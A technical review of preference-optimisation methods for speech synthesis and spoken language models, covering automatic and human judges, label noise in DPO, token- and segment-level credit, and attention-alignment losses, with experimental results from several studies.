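| UTMOS | 53.7 |
| DNSMOS | 57.9 |
| WER | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1 |
| Judge trained on the human labels | 77.2 |

Speaker similarity did worse than chance, so ranking these pairs by it alone would have rejected the more natural utterance more than half the time. The test was biased against WER because the researchers left out pairs whose WERs differed by 12 points or more, and word errors would often have decided the listeners' choice on those pairs. The test also measures only naturalness, which neither WER nor speaker similarity is meant to capture.

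Judges can be less accurate on new material. Xueyao Zhang and colleagues paired 500 recordings by two voice actors with copies from a commercial cloning system, and treated the recording as the more natural of the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the recording 50.8% of the time and the trained judge 62.4%. When the trained judge erred on the main test, it sometimes favoured clean but robotic speech over livelier speech with a little noise, or perfect articulation over natural rhythm. A speech model tuned on its labels could learn the same bias.

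Newer general-purpose models still fall short of human listeners as judges. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a dubbing task in which the judge hears an English original and two Japanese versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the majority of three listeners on 71.3% of the pairs. One listener from the panel matched it on 85.8%, although that listener's own vote counts towards the majority. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), an automated judge of acted dialogue agreed with individual annotators on 65–73% of comparisons, with half credit when only one of the two called a tie. *GSRM* attributes the weakness mainly to difficulty extracting fine vocal cues from the audio, rather than to reasoning about them.

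Ties are a particular problem for pair labels because DPO learns from arbitrary choices too. When Huo and colleagues asked about separate qualities such as timing and emotion, listeners heard no difference in 55.1% of judgements, while Gemini reported a tie in only 19.8%.

### How often listeners agree with each other

In *SpeechJudge*, two annotators agreed on 50.7% of pairs when they could call a tie, and on 69.0% after the researchers removed ties. Agreement was 74.4% on ordinary Chinese speech and 61.7% on ordinary English. The annotators were mostly native Mandarin speakers, which may explain the difference.

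These figures give a rough error rate for labels from one person. Suppose each listener reports the majority view with probability $p$, independently and equally often for every pair. Two listeners then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.69 gives $p = 0.81$, so about 19% of single-listener labels would go against the majority. The same calculation gives 26% for the English pairs. In practice, disagreements cluster on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less because neither utterance is much better.

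Huo and colleagues' results show the same clustering. After supervised training, their judge was right on 81.8% of pairs where the panel was unanimous but only 52.2% of pairs where it was split. Keeping only unanimous pairs therefore makes labels more reliable, but also removes the subtle differences that a strong speech model may most need to learn.

### Whether better labels produced better speech

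A judge that agrees more often with listeners should give better pairs, but there is little evidence that it leads to better speech. In *SpeechJudge*, the offline DPO run with the judge's labels improved naturalness by 0.21 points. DPO on the same INTP pairs with their original WER labels improved it by 0.18 (± 0.07), and DPO on about 42,000 of the human-labelled pairs improved it by 0.16 (± 0.08). The test used 70 samples per model and could not distinguish such similar gains.

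The difference was clearer in accuracy, which the judge was not trained to measure separately. Average WER fell from 11.73% to 9.19% with the WER labels and to 8.51% with the judge's. Listeners judged 87% and 91% of the samples correct, respectively. The judge's labels may have worked better because the judge also detects slurred or mispronounced words that a recogniser transcribes correctly.

### Labels that carry their uncertainty

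Instead of discarding disputed labels, a developer can give them a different weight. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Human Feedback*, do so with a method called uncertainty-aware optimisation (UNO). Like KTO, it needs only good and bad utterances, not pairs, but each label also has an uncertainty $u$ that reflects disagreement between annotators. The loss is

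$$1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{u}-Z\right) \text{ for good utterances}, \qquad 1-\sigma\!\left(Z-\frac{\Delta}{u}\right) \text{ for bad ones},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the utterance's log-probability and $Z$ estimates the model's average distance from the reference. A label with low uncertainty pulls harder at first. Its pull also fades after a smaller change, just as a larger β has both effects in DPO.

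Chen and colleagues simulated most of their labels. They trained networks on a public collection of human ratings, with about 18 ratings per clip, then used the networks to predict the average rating and the disagreement among raters for 400 utterances from VoiceCraft, an autoregressive model with 330 million parameters. Training VoiceCraft on these utterances and their predicted ratings lowered its WER from 8.4% to 2.6%. In a test with ten listeners, its average naturalness rating rose from 3.38 to 4.06 out of 5.

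In a smaller experiment, three people labelled the utterances. $u$ was 0.1 if they all agreed and 0.5 if they split two to one. The tuned model scored 3.98, but the same three people rated it, so the result may partly reflect their tastes.

The uncertainty weights contributed little to average quality. With a constant in place of the weight $u$, predicted MOS rose from 3.65 to 4.24, while the full method reached 4.31. The balance of good and bad examples mattered more. Predicted MOS was 4.20 with 50 good and 200 bad utterances, but 4.01 with 200 good and 50 bad. Chen and colleagues explain that the model needs enough bad examples to cover its different failures.

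### What DPO does with wrong labels

Suppose one utterance in every pair is plainly better, but 30% of the labels point the wrong way. A Bradley-Terry model that treats all the pairs alike should then predict a 70% preference for the better utterance:

$$\sigma(\beta m) = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta m = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85 .$$

The implied margin is 8.5 nats at β = 0.1 and 85 nats at β = 0.01. At this margin, the wrongly and correctly labelled pairs balance. Each wrongly labelled pair pulls with strength 0.7 and each correctly labelled one with strength 0.3, but there are 70 correct labels for every 30 wrong ones. With no wrong labels, the margin would be infinite.

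A large network can fit each pair separately, because every pair has its own text and tokens. With 30% of the labels wrong, the average loss at the balance point is 0.61, only slightly below the initial 0.693. If the model instead memorises every label, right or wrong, with a scaled margin of 4, the loss falls to 0.018. Wrong labels also gain influence if the model first learns to prefer the better utterance. Once the scaled margin in favour of that utterance reaches 3 on every pair, a wrongly labelled pair has 20 times the gradient weight of a correctly labelled one, and the wrong labels together outweigh the correct ones by almost nine to one.

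A speech model that memorises a wrong label becomes less likely to read the labelled text correctly in the same voice and more likely to produce a flawed reading. How far the damage spreads to other texts depends on the network.

Researchers have developed corrections for text models. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that the share of wrong labels, $\varepsilon$, is known and subtracts their expected effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss, here with $\ell(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss:

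$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.3$ this is $1.75\,\ell(m) - 0.75\,\ell(-m)$, which averages out to the loss on clean labels but has no lower bound. As the margin grows, the gradient levels off at 60% of its initial size instead of falling to zero. That could be dangerous for a speech model whose margins already grow uncontrollably, although this is an inference from the formula.

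An older correction, label smoothing, uses $0.7\,\ell(m) + 0.3\,\ell(-m)$. This loss has its minimum at the 8.5-nat margin from the example, so it stops pushing the margin up at that point. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that its own loss was more robust to noise than label smoothing on film-review and dialogue data.

The text experiments disagree on how much harm wrong labels cause:

- In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the share of pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%.
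- In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO won 83.0% of comparisons with another model at 10% flipped labels and still won 79.6% at 30%.
- *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that 20% flipped labels cost DPO 8.7% of its performance, but cost only 2.9% with a loss that penalises selected high-risk tokens.
- *CompassDPO* (2026) found plain DPO highly sensitive at flip rates up to 30%, and corrections applied equally to all pairs helped only partly.

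No experiment appears to have flipped a known share of labels in a speech dataset. Such an experiment would cover only part of the problem, because automatic scores make systematic mistakes. A model can fit random flips only by memorising them, since they contradict one another. But if a score repeatedly rewards missing consonants, its labels are consistent, and the model can learn that rule and apply it to new sentences.

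A judge's rate of agreement with listeners does not show which of these two kinds of error the judge makes. DNSMOS and WER each agreed with listeners on 57.9% of the *SpeechJudge* pairs. But in Peng and colleagues' extraction model, ranking by WER left intelligibility almost unchanged at the best setting, while ranking by DNSMOS made it worse at every setting they tried.

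## Experiments that aim the training at local errors

A single word often decides which of two utterances is better. At 40 tokens per second, a mispronounced word lasting a quarter of a second takes up 10 of the 200 tokens in a five-second utterance, and the other 190 may be fine. The utterance-level DPO loss adds up the log-probabilities of all 200 tokens and weights them equally. *GAW-PO* (2026) raises the same objection for text models, where every token in a rejected response counts equally, whether or not it caused the rejection.

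The loss can fall even when the model remains as likely as before to mispronounce the faulty word. Suppose the log-probability of each of the 190 good tokens in the rejected utterance falls by 0.05 nats and nothing else changes. The margin is then 9.5 nats, and at β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.327.

One remedy is to replace the change in the whole utterance's log-probability with a sum over a set $M$ of selected tokens:

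$$\Delta_M(y) = \sum_{t \in M} \delta_t .$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change in token $t$'s log-probability relative to the reference model. *WavAlign* (2026) describes this restriction for models that handle both text and speech. If $M$ contains only the 10 faulty tokens, the loss in the example stays at 0.693 and training keeps adjusting their probabilities. As with several codebooks, the effect of β depends on the number of terms in the sum, so a β chosen for whole utterances may be too small for short segments.

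### Marking the faulty segment

Fine-grained preference optimisation (FPO) trains on marked segments. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech*, argue that modern systems have largely overcome faults that affect a whole utterance, such as a poor voice match, and that most remaining problems are local. They divide the local errors into two types and mark them differently:

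- Temporal modelling errors are mispronunciations, abnormal silences and unnatural prosody. The rest of the sentence usually survives, so only the faulty segment is marked.
- Semantic-phonetic alignment errors are repetitions and truncations. These tend to set off further errors, so the mark covers everything from the start of the fault to the end of the utterance.

To build the pairs, Yao and colleagues sampled several utterances per text from CosyVoice and scored each on intelligibility, predicted quality, speaker similarity and duration. They kept the best and the worst if their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.3. A speech activity detector and a recogniser that outputs timestamps then located silences and mispronunciations. To find repetitions and truncations, they compared the recogniser's output with the intended text and used forced alignment, which finds the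 time at which each word is spoken.

Prosody took more work. A text language model marked where pauses should fall, professional annotators judged the samples against those marks, and forced alignment converted the result to timestamps.

The published loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I(y^i)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l\big)\Big],$$

where $I(y^i)$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this formula multiplies the ordinary DPO loss by the number of marked tokens. Pairs with long faults would count for more, but the push would still cover both utterances from beginning to end. The description in the paper is of a loss computed only on the marked segments, which would require sums like $\Delta_M$ inside the sigmoid. The formula also uses one index $i$ for both utterances, although a given word rarely falls at the same position in each.

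Yao and colleagues compared FPO with utterance-level DPO on the same starting model. They counted an output as a bad case if its predicted MOS was below 3 or its WER above 20%:

| Training | Utterances | CER, Mandarin (%) | WER, English (%) | Bad cases, Mandarin (%) | Bad cases, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.26 | 6.97 | 31 | 24 |
| DPO | 1,000 | 7.76 | 6.54 | 17 | 13 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 4.14 | 3.85 | 9 | 8 |
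| FPO | 1,000 | 3.92 | 3.15 | 8 | 5 |
| FPO | 5,000 | 3.11 | 2.56 | 3 | 2 |

FPO with 1,000 utterances did slightly better than DPO with 5,000. In a smaller Mandarin comparison, FPO with 200 utterances had about the same CER as reverse inference optimisation (RIO) with 800. RIO selects good and bad examples from the model's own samples.

Fifteen listeners also preferred FPO to the starting model in 54.3% of comparisons, with 24.1% ties, and to the DPO model in 44.2%, while they preferred the DPO model in 28.7%.

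Training on segments gives up some improvement in speaker similarity. In Mandarin, DPO raised it from 0.65 to 0.68 and RIO raised it to 0.72, while FPO reached 0.66. Voice and recording quality extend over the whole utterance, so a loss that ignores the unmarked tokens can do little to improve them.

FPO's advantage may not extend to voices from outside the training corpus. Another group, Wang and Sun (2025), reproduced FPO and the utterance-level method from *SpeechAlign* on CosyVoice in *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward*. With voices from the training corpus, FPO had a WER of 3.15% and *SpeechAlign* 3.80%. With voices from two other corpora, FPO had 5.94% and *SpeechAlign* 5.90%.

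Their 3.15% matches Yao and colleagues' English result to two decimal places, even though the starting model scored 5.25% in one study and 6.97% in the other. The match may be chance, but it makes the first comparison less convincing as a replication. It does not affect the tie on new voices.

### Estimating a weight for each token

Targets can also come from utterance-level labels alone. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (Kotoge and Sasaki, 2025) presents token-level Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (TKTO), which, like KTO, needs no preference pairs.

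The test case is the Japanese word 辛い, which is read as *karai* when it means "spicy" and *tsurai* when it means "hard", so only the rest of the sentence determines the reading. A language model wrote 5,000 sentences with the word, half for each reading, and a speech model generated five samples per sentence in each of two voices. A desirable sample had the correct reading and the lowest character error rate (CER), and an undesirable one had the wrong reading and the highest CER.

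TKTO finds the important tokens by training two extra models with KTO. The first, $\pi^+$, learns from the correct labels. The second, $\pi^-$, learns from the same utterances with every label reversed. A token that $\pi^+$ finds much more likely than $\pi^-$ does is probably one that makes an utterance good. Its weight is

$$w_t = \exp\!\big(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}(\rho_t,\, -2,\, 2)\big).$$

The log-ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's log-probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log-probability under $\pi^-$, and $\mu$ is 1 in desirable utterances and −1 in undesirable ones. The clamp keeps the log-ratio between −2 and 2, so weights lie between 0.14 and 7.4. A token to which both models assign the same probability has a weight of 1.

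The final model then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TKTO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\, v_t\Big], \qquad v_t = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(r_t - z_t)\big) & \text{desirable}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z_t - r_t)\big) & \text{undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the change in the token's log-probability relative to the reference model. The baseline $z_t$ is the KL divergence between the current and reference models' next-token distributions, which the optimiser treats as a constant. Each token now has its own sigmoid, so a token that has already changed enough stops pulling while others continue. In DPO, one sigmoid covers the whole pair.

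For tokens of the target word in undesirable samples, the log-ratio averaged −1.54, compared with 0.12 over all tokens. Kotoge and Sasaki report that targeted tokens receive a 12.8 times stronger reward, which matches the ratio of the absolute values of these two numbers. The weights differ less, because in an undesirable sample a log-ratio of −1.54 gives a weight of about 4.7 and a log-ratio of 0.12 gives about 0.9. The undesirable samples formed two groups, and in one of them the two models hardly differed, so the method missed some of the wrong readings.

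The starting model was CosyVoice 2, fine-tuned on 20,000 hours of Japanese. These are the results for the female voice:

| Training | Data | Correct readings (%) | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.3 | 12.8 |
| DPO | 1,500 pairs | 70.6 | 12.0 |
| KTO | Paired samples | 65.4 | 6.6 |
| TKTO | Paired samples | 68.1 | 5.9 |
| KTO | 9,000 unpaired utterances | 93.3 | 7.9 |
| TKTO | 9,000 unpaired utterances | 94.9 | 7.5 |

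The two headline results come from different models. The model trained on unpaired data raised accuracy from 68.3% to 94.9%, a relative gain of 39%, and reduced CER by 41%. The model trained on paired data reduced CER from 12.8% to 5.9%, a relative fall of 54%, but read the target word no better than before.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the data rather than the token weights. With unpaired utterances, KTO without the weights reached 93.3%, and TKTO added 1.6 points. For the male voice, TKTO added only 0.6 points, from 95.2% to 95.8%. The weights affected accuracy more with paired data, but only brought it back to roughly its starting level. Most of the fall in CER on paired samples came from replacing DPO with KTO rather than from the weights.

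The unpaired set has 9,000 utterances and the paired set has 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 utterances, so the unpaired set provides three times as much usable speech. A sentence yields a pair only if its samples include both a correct and a wrong reading. If all five samples are wrong, DPO has no chosen utterance and the sentence is left out, although it may be the kind of sentence the model most needs to learn. KTO and TKTO can still use those samples as undesirable examples.

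Paired training also leaves out sentences that the generating model always reads correctly. Kotoge and Sasaki emphasise this omission, and think it makes the model overfit to the undesirable examples. Training on unpaired data, once without the sentences the model always reads correctly and once without those it always misreads, would show which explanation matters more.

Every sentence in the experiment contains the same ambiguous word, 辛い, so the important tokens are unusually easy to find. Across thousands of utterances, differences in breath and timing should largely average out, while the reading of 辛い always matches the label. In an ordinary dataset, one utterance might get a surname wrong and the next might repeat a phrase, so $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ would have far fewer examples of each error. No experiment has tested TKTO on such a mixture. The evidence on naturalness is also slight,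 because only one listener rated the models, giving the starting model 4.15 and TKTO 4.26.

TKTO training raised the average log-likelihood of desirable tokens but not of undesirable ones, whereas supervised training on good samples raised both. The plot therefore shows no likelihood displacement.

### Keeping the model's place in the text

A few attention heads track which part of the text the model is speaking, and skips and loops happen when this tracking fails. Researchers trained such heads directly before combining the idea with DPO. *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (2024) used an extra loss to make attention move steadily from left to right through the text. *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* (2025) reports that a score for the quality of the alignment between text and speech correlates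 strongly with hallucinations.

Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026), in *AlignDPO*, add such a loss to DPO. Their model has 530 million parameters and generates a single stream of 40 tokens per second. They first look for attention heads that already follow the text. Each speech token spreads its attention over the phonemes (units of pronunciation) of the sentence, and $A_{t,j}$ is the share that speech token $t$ gives to phoneme $j$. The test score borrows from connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method developed for speech recognition:

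$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\frac{1}{L}\log \sum_{\pi}\prod_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,\pi_t}.$$

The sum runs over every path $\pi$ that assigns the $T$ speech tokens to the $L$ phonemes in order without skipping a phoneme. An extra "blank" column lets a speech token match no phoneme.

If three speech tokens give the first of two phonemes 90%, 50% and 10% of their attention, and the blank is ignored, the two possible paths each have a probability of 0.405 and the score is 0.11. If these percentages are reversed, so that the model attends to the second phoneme first, each path has a probability of 0.005 and the score is 2.30. A low score means that attention moves through the sentence in the right order.

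Only three of the model's 336 heads scored below 2, the cutoff that Zhou and colleagues chose. Preference training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{CTC}}(y_w),$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ and β = 0.05. The new term applies to those three heads and only to the chosen utterance. The DPO term still covers the whole pair, so this method does not mark any particular word as wrong. It aims at a common cause of local errors instead.

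The 156,000 pairs came from an automatic pipeline:

1. Zhou and colleagues combined 500,000 ordinary sentences with one voice prompt each, and 3,000 difficult texts, including phone numbers and tongue twisters, with ten prompts each.
2. The starting model generated 20 to 30 candidates for every combination.
3. Candidates went into a clean group or a hallucinated group according to whether their words matched the text. In texts under ten words, one error was acceptable in the clean group, but any missing word put a candidate in the other group.
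4. WER, speaker similarity and an alignment score determined the best candidate in the clean group and the rejected one in the other.
5. A pair survived only if the chosen utterance also had the higher speaker similarity and two recognisers agreed on both utterances.

The resulting speech came to 1,600 hours, more than the 980 hours of the original training data.

On 706 English sentences, an automatic detector flagged skipped, repeated or invented words in 29.75% of the starting model's outputs, 15.01% after DPO and 11.33% after AlignDPO. WER fell from 14.2% to 7.0% with DPO and 5.2% with AlignDPO. Severe cases, with at least four wrong content words, fell from 4.39% to 1.42% with DPO and 0.57% with AlignDPO. DPO on the same pairs therefore accounts for most of the improvement. AlignDPO's attention term reduces the flagged rate by a further 3.7 percentage points, a statistically significant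 difference (p = 0.026).

The detector's percentages overstate how often the models hallucinated. In a blind check of 160 outputs, it found about 95% of the real errors, but only 49% of the outputs it flagged contained one. Many of the false alarms involved rare words. The false alarms should affect all the models similarly and largely cancel when the models are compared.

People found hallucinations in 24 of the starting model's outputs, 10 of DPO's and 5 of AlignDPO's, out of about 53 for each. The counts support the same ranking, although the difference between 10 and 5 could easily be chance on its own. They do not give the overall error rates, because the checked outputs were probably harder than average. People found errors in 45% of the starting model's checked outputs, but at the precision and recall from the check, the 29.75% rate would correspond to about 15% real errors.

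In a separate test of naturalness, 15 listeners heard 30 sentences that every model had read without hallucinations. They preferred AlignDPO to DPO by 46.0% to 33.6%, and to the starting model by 54.7% to 28.2%. The attention term therefore seems to improve naturalness too, or at least does not reduce it.

### When attention becomes too sharp

To test whether pushing attention harder to follow the text is better, Zhou and colleagues added the attention term to supervised training with a weight that rose to 1. They measured the sharpness of attention by its entropy, in nats, while the model generated freely. An entropy of 1.01 is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 2.7 phonemes, and 0.08 to attending to almost exactly one.

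| Model | Entropy | CTC score in free generation | Outputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.01 | 2.67 | 29.75 |
| Supervised training with the attention term | 0.08 | 2.12 | 28.61 |
| DPO | 0.84 | 1.70 | 15.01 |
| AlignDPO | 0.48 | 1.13 | 11.33 |
| AlignDPO, started from the sharpened model | 0.07 | 1.61 | 15.58 |

The sharpened model hallucinated almost as much as the starting model, and the difference was not significant. Its attention was narrow but often in the wrong place, as its worse CTC score reflects. A model that spreads its attention over several neighbouring phonemes may still attend to the correct one after a small slip. When nearly all the attention is on a single phoneme, the model has less information to recover with. This is an inference, but it fits what happened when Zhou and colleagues limited attention to a narrow window during generation. The flagged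 rate for the sharpened AlignDPO model rose from 15.6% to 61.9%, but was only 17.4% with a wider window.

The same window method, which needs no training, lowered the flagged rate from 29.75% to 22.24% for the starting model and from 11.33% to 9.63% for AlignDPO. It barely affected the DPO model.

DPO's result complicates the account. DPO halved the flagged rate, yet when the DPO model and the starting model processed the same recorded speech, their attention maps were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999. The DPO model's attention followed the text better only during free generation, and this may be partly an effect of choosing better tokens rather than the cause.

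### Why the rejected utterances are left out

Applying the attention term to both utterances of each pair seems harmless, since a model should always read from left to right. Zhou and colleagues tried it and evaluated the result on the 706 ordinary sentences and on 500 difficult ones of up to 50 words, with tongue twisters, postcodes and hesitant conversational speech:

| Training | Flagged, ordinary (%) | WER, ordinary (%) | WER, difficult (%) | Severe cases, difficult (%) |
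|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.01 | 7.0 | 29.7 | 33.2 |
| Attention term on both utterances | 10.34 | 5.0 | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| Attention term on the chosen utterance (AlignDPO) | 11.33 | 5.2 | 27.0 | 29.6 |

On ordinary sentences the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. On difficult ones, training on both utterances gave up the whole improvement over DPO.

One possible reason is that the formula requires every permitted path to visit every phoneme, including those the rejected utterance never pronounced. If the audio skips a phrase, the term still rewards attention for passing through it, so some speech tokens must be matched to words that were not spoken. If the audio repeats a phrase, attention cannot go back to the words being repeated. In either case, the head learns an orderly path through the text that does not match the audio.

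Zhou and colleagues conclude that these false alignments go unnoticed in short utterances but matter in long ones. The model has few opportunities to lose its place in a short sentence, so a slightly unreliable position may have no audible effect. In a 50-word text, the same error can lead to a long skip. They did not test this explanation by measuring attention separately for skips and repetitions.

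Even AlignDPO misread more than a quarter of the words in the difficult set, if the recogniser is right. The detector flagged about 67% of outputs in that set for every version, so it was no longer useful for comparing the versions.

### Testing local credit on its own

FPO and DPO trained on the same number of utterances, but FPO had extra information in the marks. A stricter test would compare training with and without local credit, using the same marks and training method. The closest example is *LoCA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an online method for VoxCPM2, which generates speech step by step but as continuous values instead of tokens. *LoCA* starts with an ordinary utterance-level advantage and redistributes it among the frames.

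A recogniser transcribes each sample, and an aligner finds the times of the wrong words. Frames with errors get a label of 0, and the others get 1. The software subtracts the utterance's average label from each frame's label, multiplies the result by 0.2, and adds it to the utterance-level advantage. In the paper's example, four of ten labelled frames are faulty, so the average is 0.6. If the utterance-level advantage is 0.05, a faulty frame gets 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07 and a good frame gets 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. Training can therefore discourage a wrong word while encouraging the rest of the utterance.

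A skipped word is harder to label because it leaves no sound. Jie Liu and colleagues mark the boundary between the neighbouring words, or a window of 80 milliseconds if there is no gap. Frames keep the utterance-level advantage where timing is unreliable.

On 3,624 test items in seven languages, the average error rate was 5.99% before training, 5.51% after training without local credit and 4.76% after training with it. Speaker similarity was also better with local credit (0.691) than without it (0.675). This comparison is better evidence for local credit than the one between FPO and DPO, but it comes from one model and one training run per setting, and the checkpoints were selected using the same kinds of scores.

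*M5-TTS* (2026) describes a similar approach for discrete codes. It disables the utterance-level CER reward and assigns character errors to frames. All 16 codes in a frame share the same advantage, so the training signal shows which frame to correct but not which codebook caused the error.

Wang and Sun score every word using Whisper's attention rather than transcription errors. They give Whisper the generated audio and the intended text, then examine where its attention falls for each word. Concentrated attention suggests clear articulation, and attention that stalls or moves backwards suggests a stutter or an awkward pause. Their online training compares each word with the same word in eight samples of the sentence.

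Training with a separate score for each word reduced CosyVoice's WER from 5.25% to 3.21% with familiar voices and from 8.92% to 4.54% with new ones. Twenty listeners preferred the trained model to the starting model by 39.2% to 29.7% on familiar voices. The WER measurements came from a smaller Whisper model than the one that scored the words, so the two models may share some mistakes. No run averaged the word scores into one reward per utterance, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from scoring words separately.

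### What the extra precision costs

Each method moves some of the work from collecting more pairs to extracting more information from each one:

| Method | Source of the local signal | Additional requirement | Closest available comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | Timestamps of faults | Recogniser, aligner and people to judge prosody | DPO with five times as many utterances |
| TKTO | Difference between two models | Two extra training runs | KTO on the same unpaired utterances |
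| AlignDPO | Attention from speech to text | Access to attention maps during training | DPO on the same pairs |

FPO's 1,000 utterances with marked faults did about as well as 5,000 unmarked ones, so marking saves money only if a marked utterance costs less than five times as much as an unmarked one. Automatic scores can supply ordinary pairs for little more than the cost of computing the scores, whereas Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their manual annotation is slow and harder per sample than labelling whole utterances. FPO therefore looks most useful for faults that software can locate, and for prosody errors when an expert has to listen to every pair anyway.

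Marking errors automatically introduces mistakes from the recogniser and the aligner. If the recogniser mistranscribed a rare name, a correct pronunciation would be marked as an error, and segment-level training would then concentrate its whole update on that name.

A trained detector can simplify the marking. In *Enhancing Stability and Fidelity for Zero-shot TTS with A Multi-Level Evaluator*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained one on 20,000 generated utterances. The segments it predicted and the marked segments overlapped for 78% of the time covered by either. They used it for segment-level DPO on the non-autoregressive F5-TTS, and WER fell from 1.73% to 1.55% before further training made the model worse.

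TKTO needs no aligner or extra labels, but the quality of its weights depends on the two models that produce them. *PORT* (2026) raises this concern about TIS-DPO, the text method that TKTO's weighting scheme comes from. The additional model also requires more computation and may generalise poorly to new examples. TKTO's small gain over ordinary KTO on unpaired data suggests trying KTO first, since it is simpler.

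AlignDPO adds no computation when the finished model generates speech. Training needs the attention maps, which the usual fast attention software does not expose, so Zhou and colleagues had to switch to a slower implementation. The method also requires attention heads that already follow the text, and they tested it on only one model. The attention loss needs no external aligner, but they used one to rank the candidates for the preference pairs.

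Generating those candidates was the most demanding step. With 530,000 combinations of text and voice and 20 to 30 samples each, the full procedure produces 10.6 to 15.9 million utterances, at least 30 times as many as the 348,000 behind Hussain and colleagues' DPO pairs. The DPO baseline used the same pairs, so the attention term did not add to this number, but no experiment shows whether the term would help as much with a smaller set.

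A developer who can locate errors may not need preference training to correct them. Hualei Wang and colleagues also used their detector to find faulty segments in generated speech and regenerate only those. This lowered VoiceCraft's WER from 7.56% to 5.11%. F5-TTS had a WER of 1.42% with this method, lower than the 1.55% it had with segment-level DPO. However, the detector and the repair must run every time the system generates speech.

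## Experiments on models that hold conversations or continue speech

A text-to-speech model is given its words, so the two utterances in a preference pair differ only in how the model speaks them. A model that holds a conversation also chooses the words and, in some systems, when to start speaking. A judge who cares mostly about facts will prefer a right answer in a flat voice to a wrong answer in a lively one, and DPO on the whole utterance then makes both the right answer and the flat voice more likely. Developers have tried to avoid this by limiting what the preference label covers, which tokens enter the loss, or both.

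### Continuing a recording without text

Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Align-SLM*, worked with TWIST, a model that hears the start of a recording and continues it without ever writing text. It uses a vocabulary of 500 semantic tokens. TWIST often repeats phrases or wanders off the subject, but some of its continuations are good, so its own samples can supply both sides of a pair:

1. The model hears about three seconds of an audiobook and generates five continuations.
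2. A vocoder turns the tokens into sound, and Whisper transcribes it.
3. Mistral 7B, a text language model, rates each transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it is after the opening words.
4. A continuation can be chosen if it scores at least 3 and repeats itself little. It can be rejected if it scores 1 or repeats itself too much.

Auto-BLEU measures repetition as the share of two-word sequences that occur more than once in the same text. "You go back and then you go back" contains seven two-word sequences, and "you go" and "go back" each occur twice, making up four of the seven, so its auto-BLEU is 0.57. The limit was 0.1 because most real continuations fall below it. For the 7-billion-parameter TWIST, these rules produced about 63,000 pairs from 247,000 recordings.

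Lin and colleagues also tried ranking by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Repetitive text has very low perplexity, so they again applied the auto-BLEU limit to the chosen sample in each pair. In the 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST, DPO on these pairs cut perplexity from 114.9 to 52.1, but accuracy at picking the right ending to a spoken story fell from 69.7% to 67.7%. DPO on pairs ranked by Mistral's ratings cut perplexity only to 100.5 but raised story accuracy to 74.2%. Ranking by perplexity appears to favour grammatical text more than text that makes sense.

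The larger model gained more. In the easier story test, the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, and in the harder one it is written to mislead. Guessing would give 50% on both:

| 7B TWIST | Easier stories (%) | Harder stories (%) | Mistral rating | GPT-4o rating | Predicted MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 75.4 | 55.1 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.80 |
| One round | 83.8 | 59.1 | 2.89 | 3.50 | 4.08 |
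| Two rounds | 85.6 | 58.2 | 3.22 | 3.56 | 4.09 |
| Two rounds, nearly four times the pairs | 86.8 | 61.1 | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.99 |
| (real continuations) | – | – | 2.89 | 4.25 | 4.02 |

The second round used new samples and stricter thresholds, requiring a score of at least 4 for chosen continuations and at most 2 for rejected ones. After two rounds, the model scored above real audiobooks when rated by Mistral, which had also labelled its preference pairs, but well below them when rated by GPT-4o. Part of the gain therefore seems specific to Mistral's ratings.

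Listeners also found the tuned model's continuations more meaningful, rating them 3.73 out of 5 compared with 3.48 for the original model's. They rated real continuations, re-synthesised from their tokens, at only 3.50. The test may not be very sensitive, since it barely separated the untuned model from a real audiobook, although Lin and colleagues suggest that audiobook sentences lose meaning without their wider context.

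Audio quality, as measured by predicted MOS, rose for the larger model and stayed within 0.06 of its starting value for the smaller one. A continuation can score well only if Whisper can transcribe it, which discourages noisy output. The tokens also carry little information about the voice, and DPO left the vocoder unchanged, so training had few ways to damage the sound. The result is therefore weak evidence about models whose tokens carry timbre and recording quality. The listening test provides no further evidence, because raters were told to ignore audio quality.

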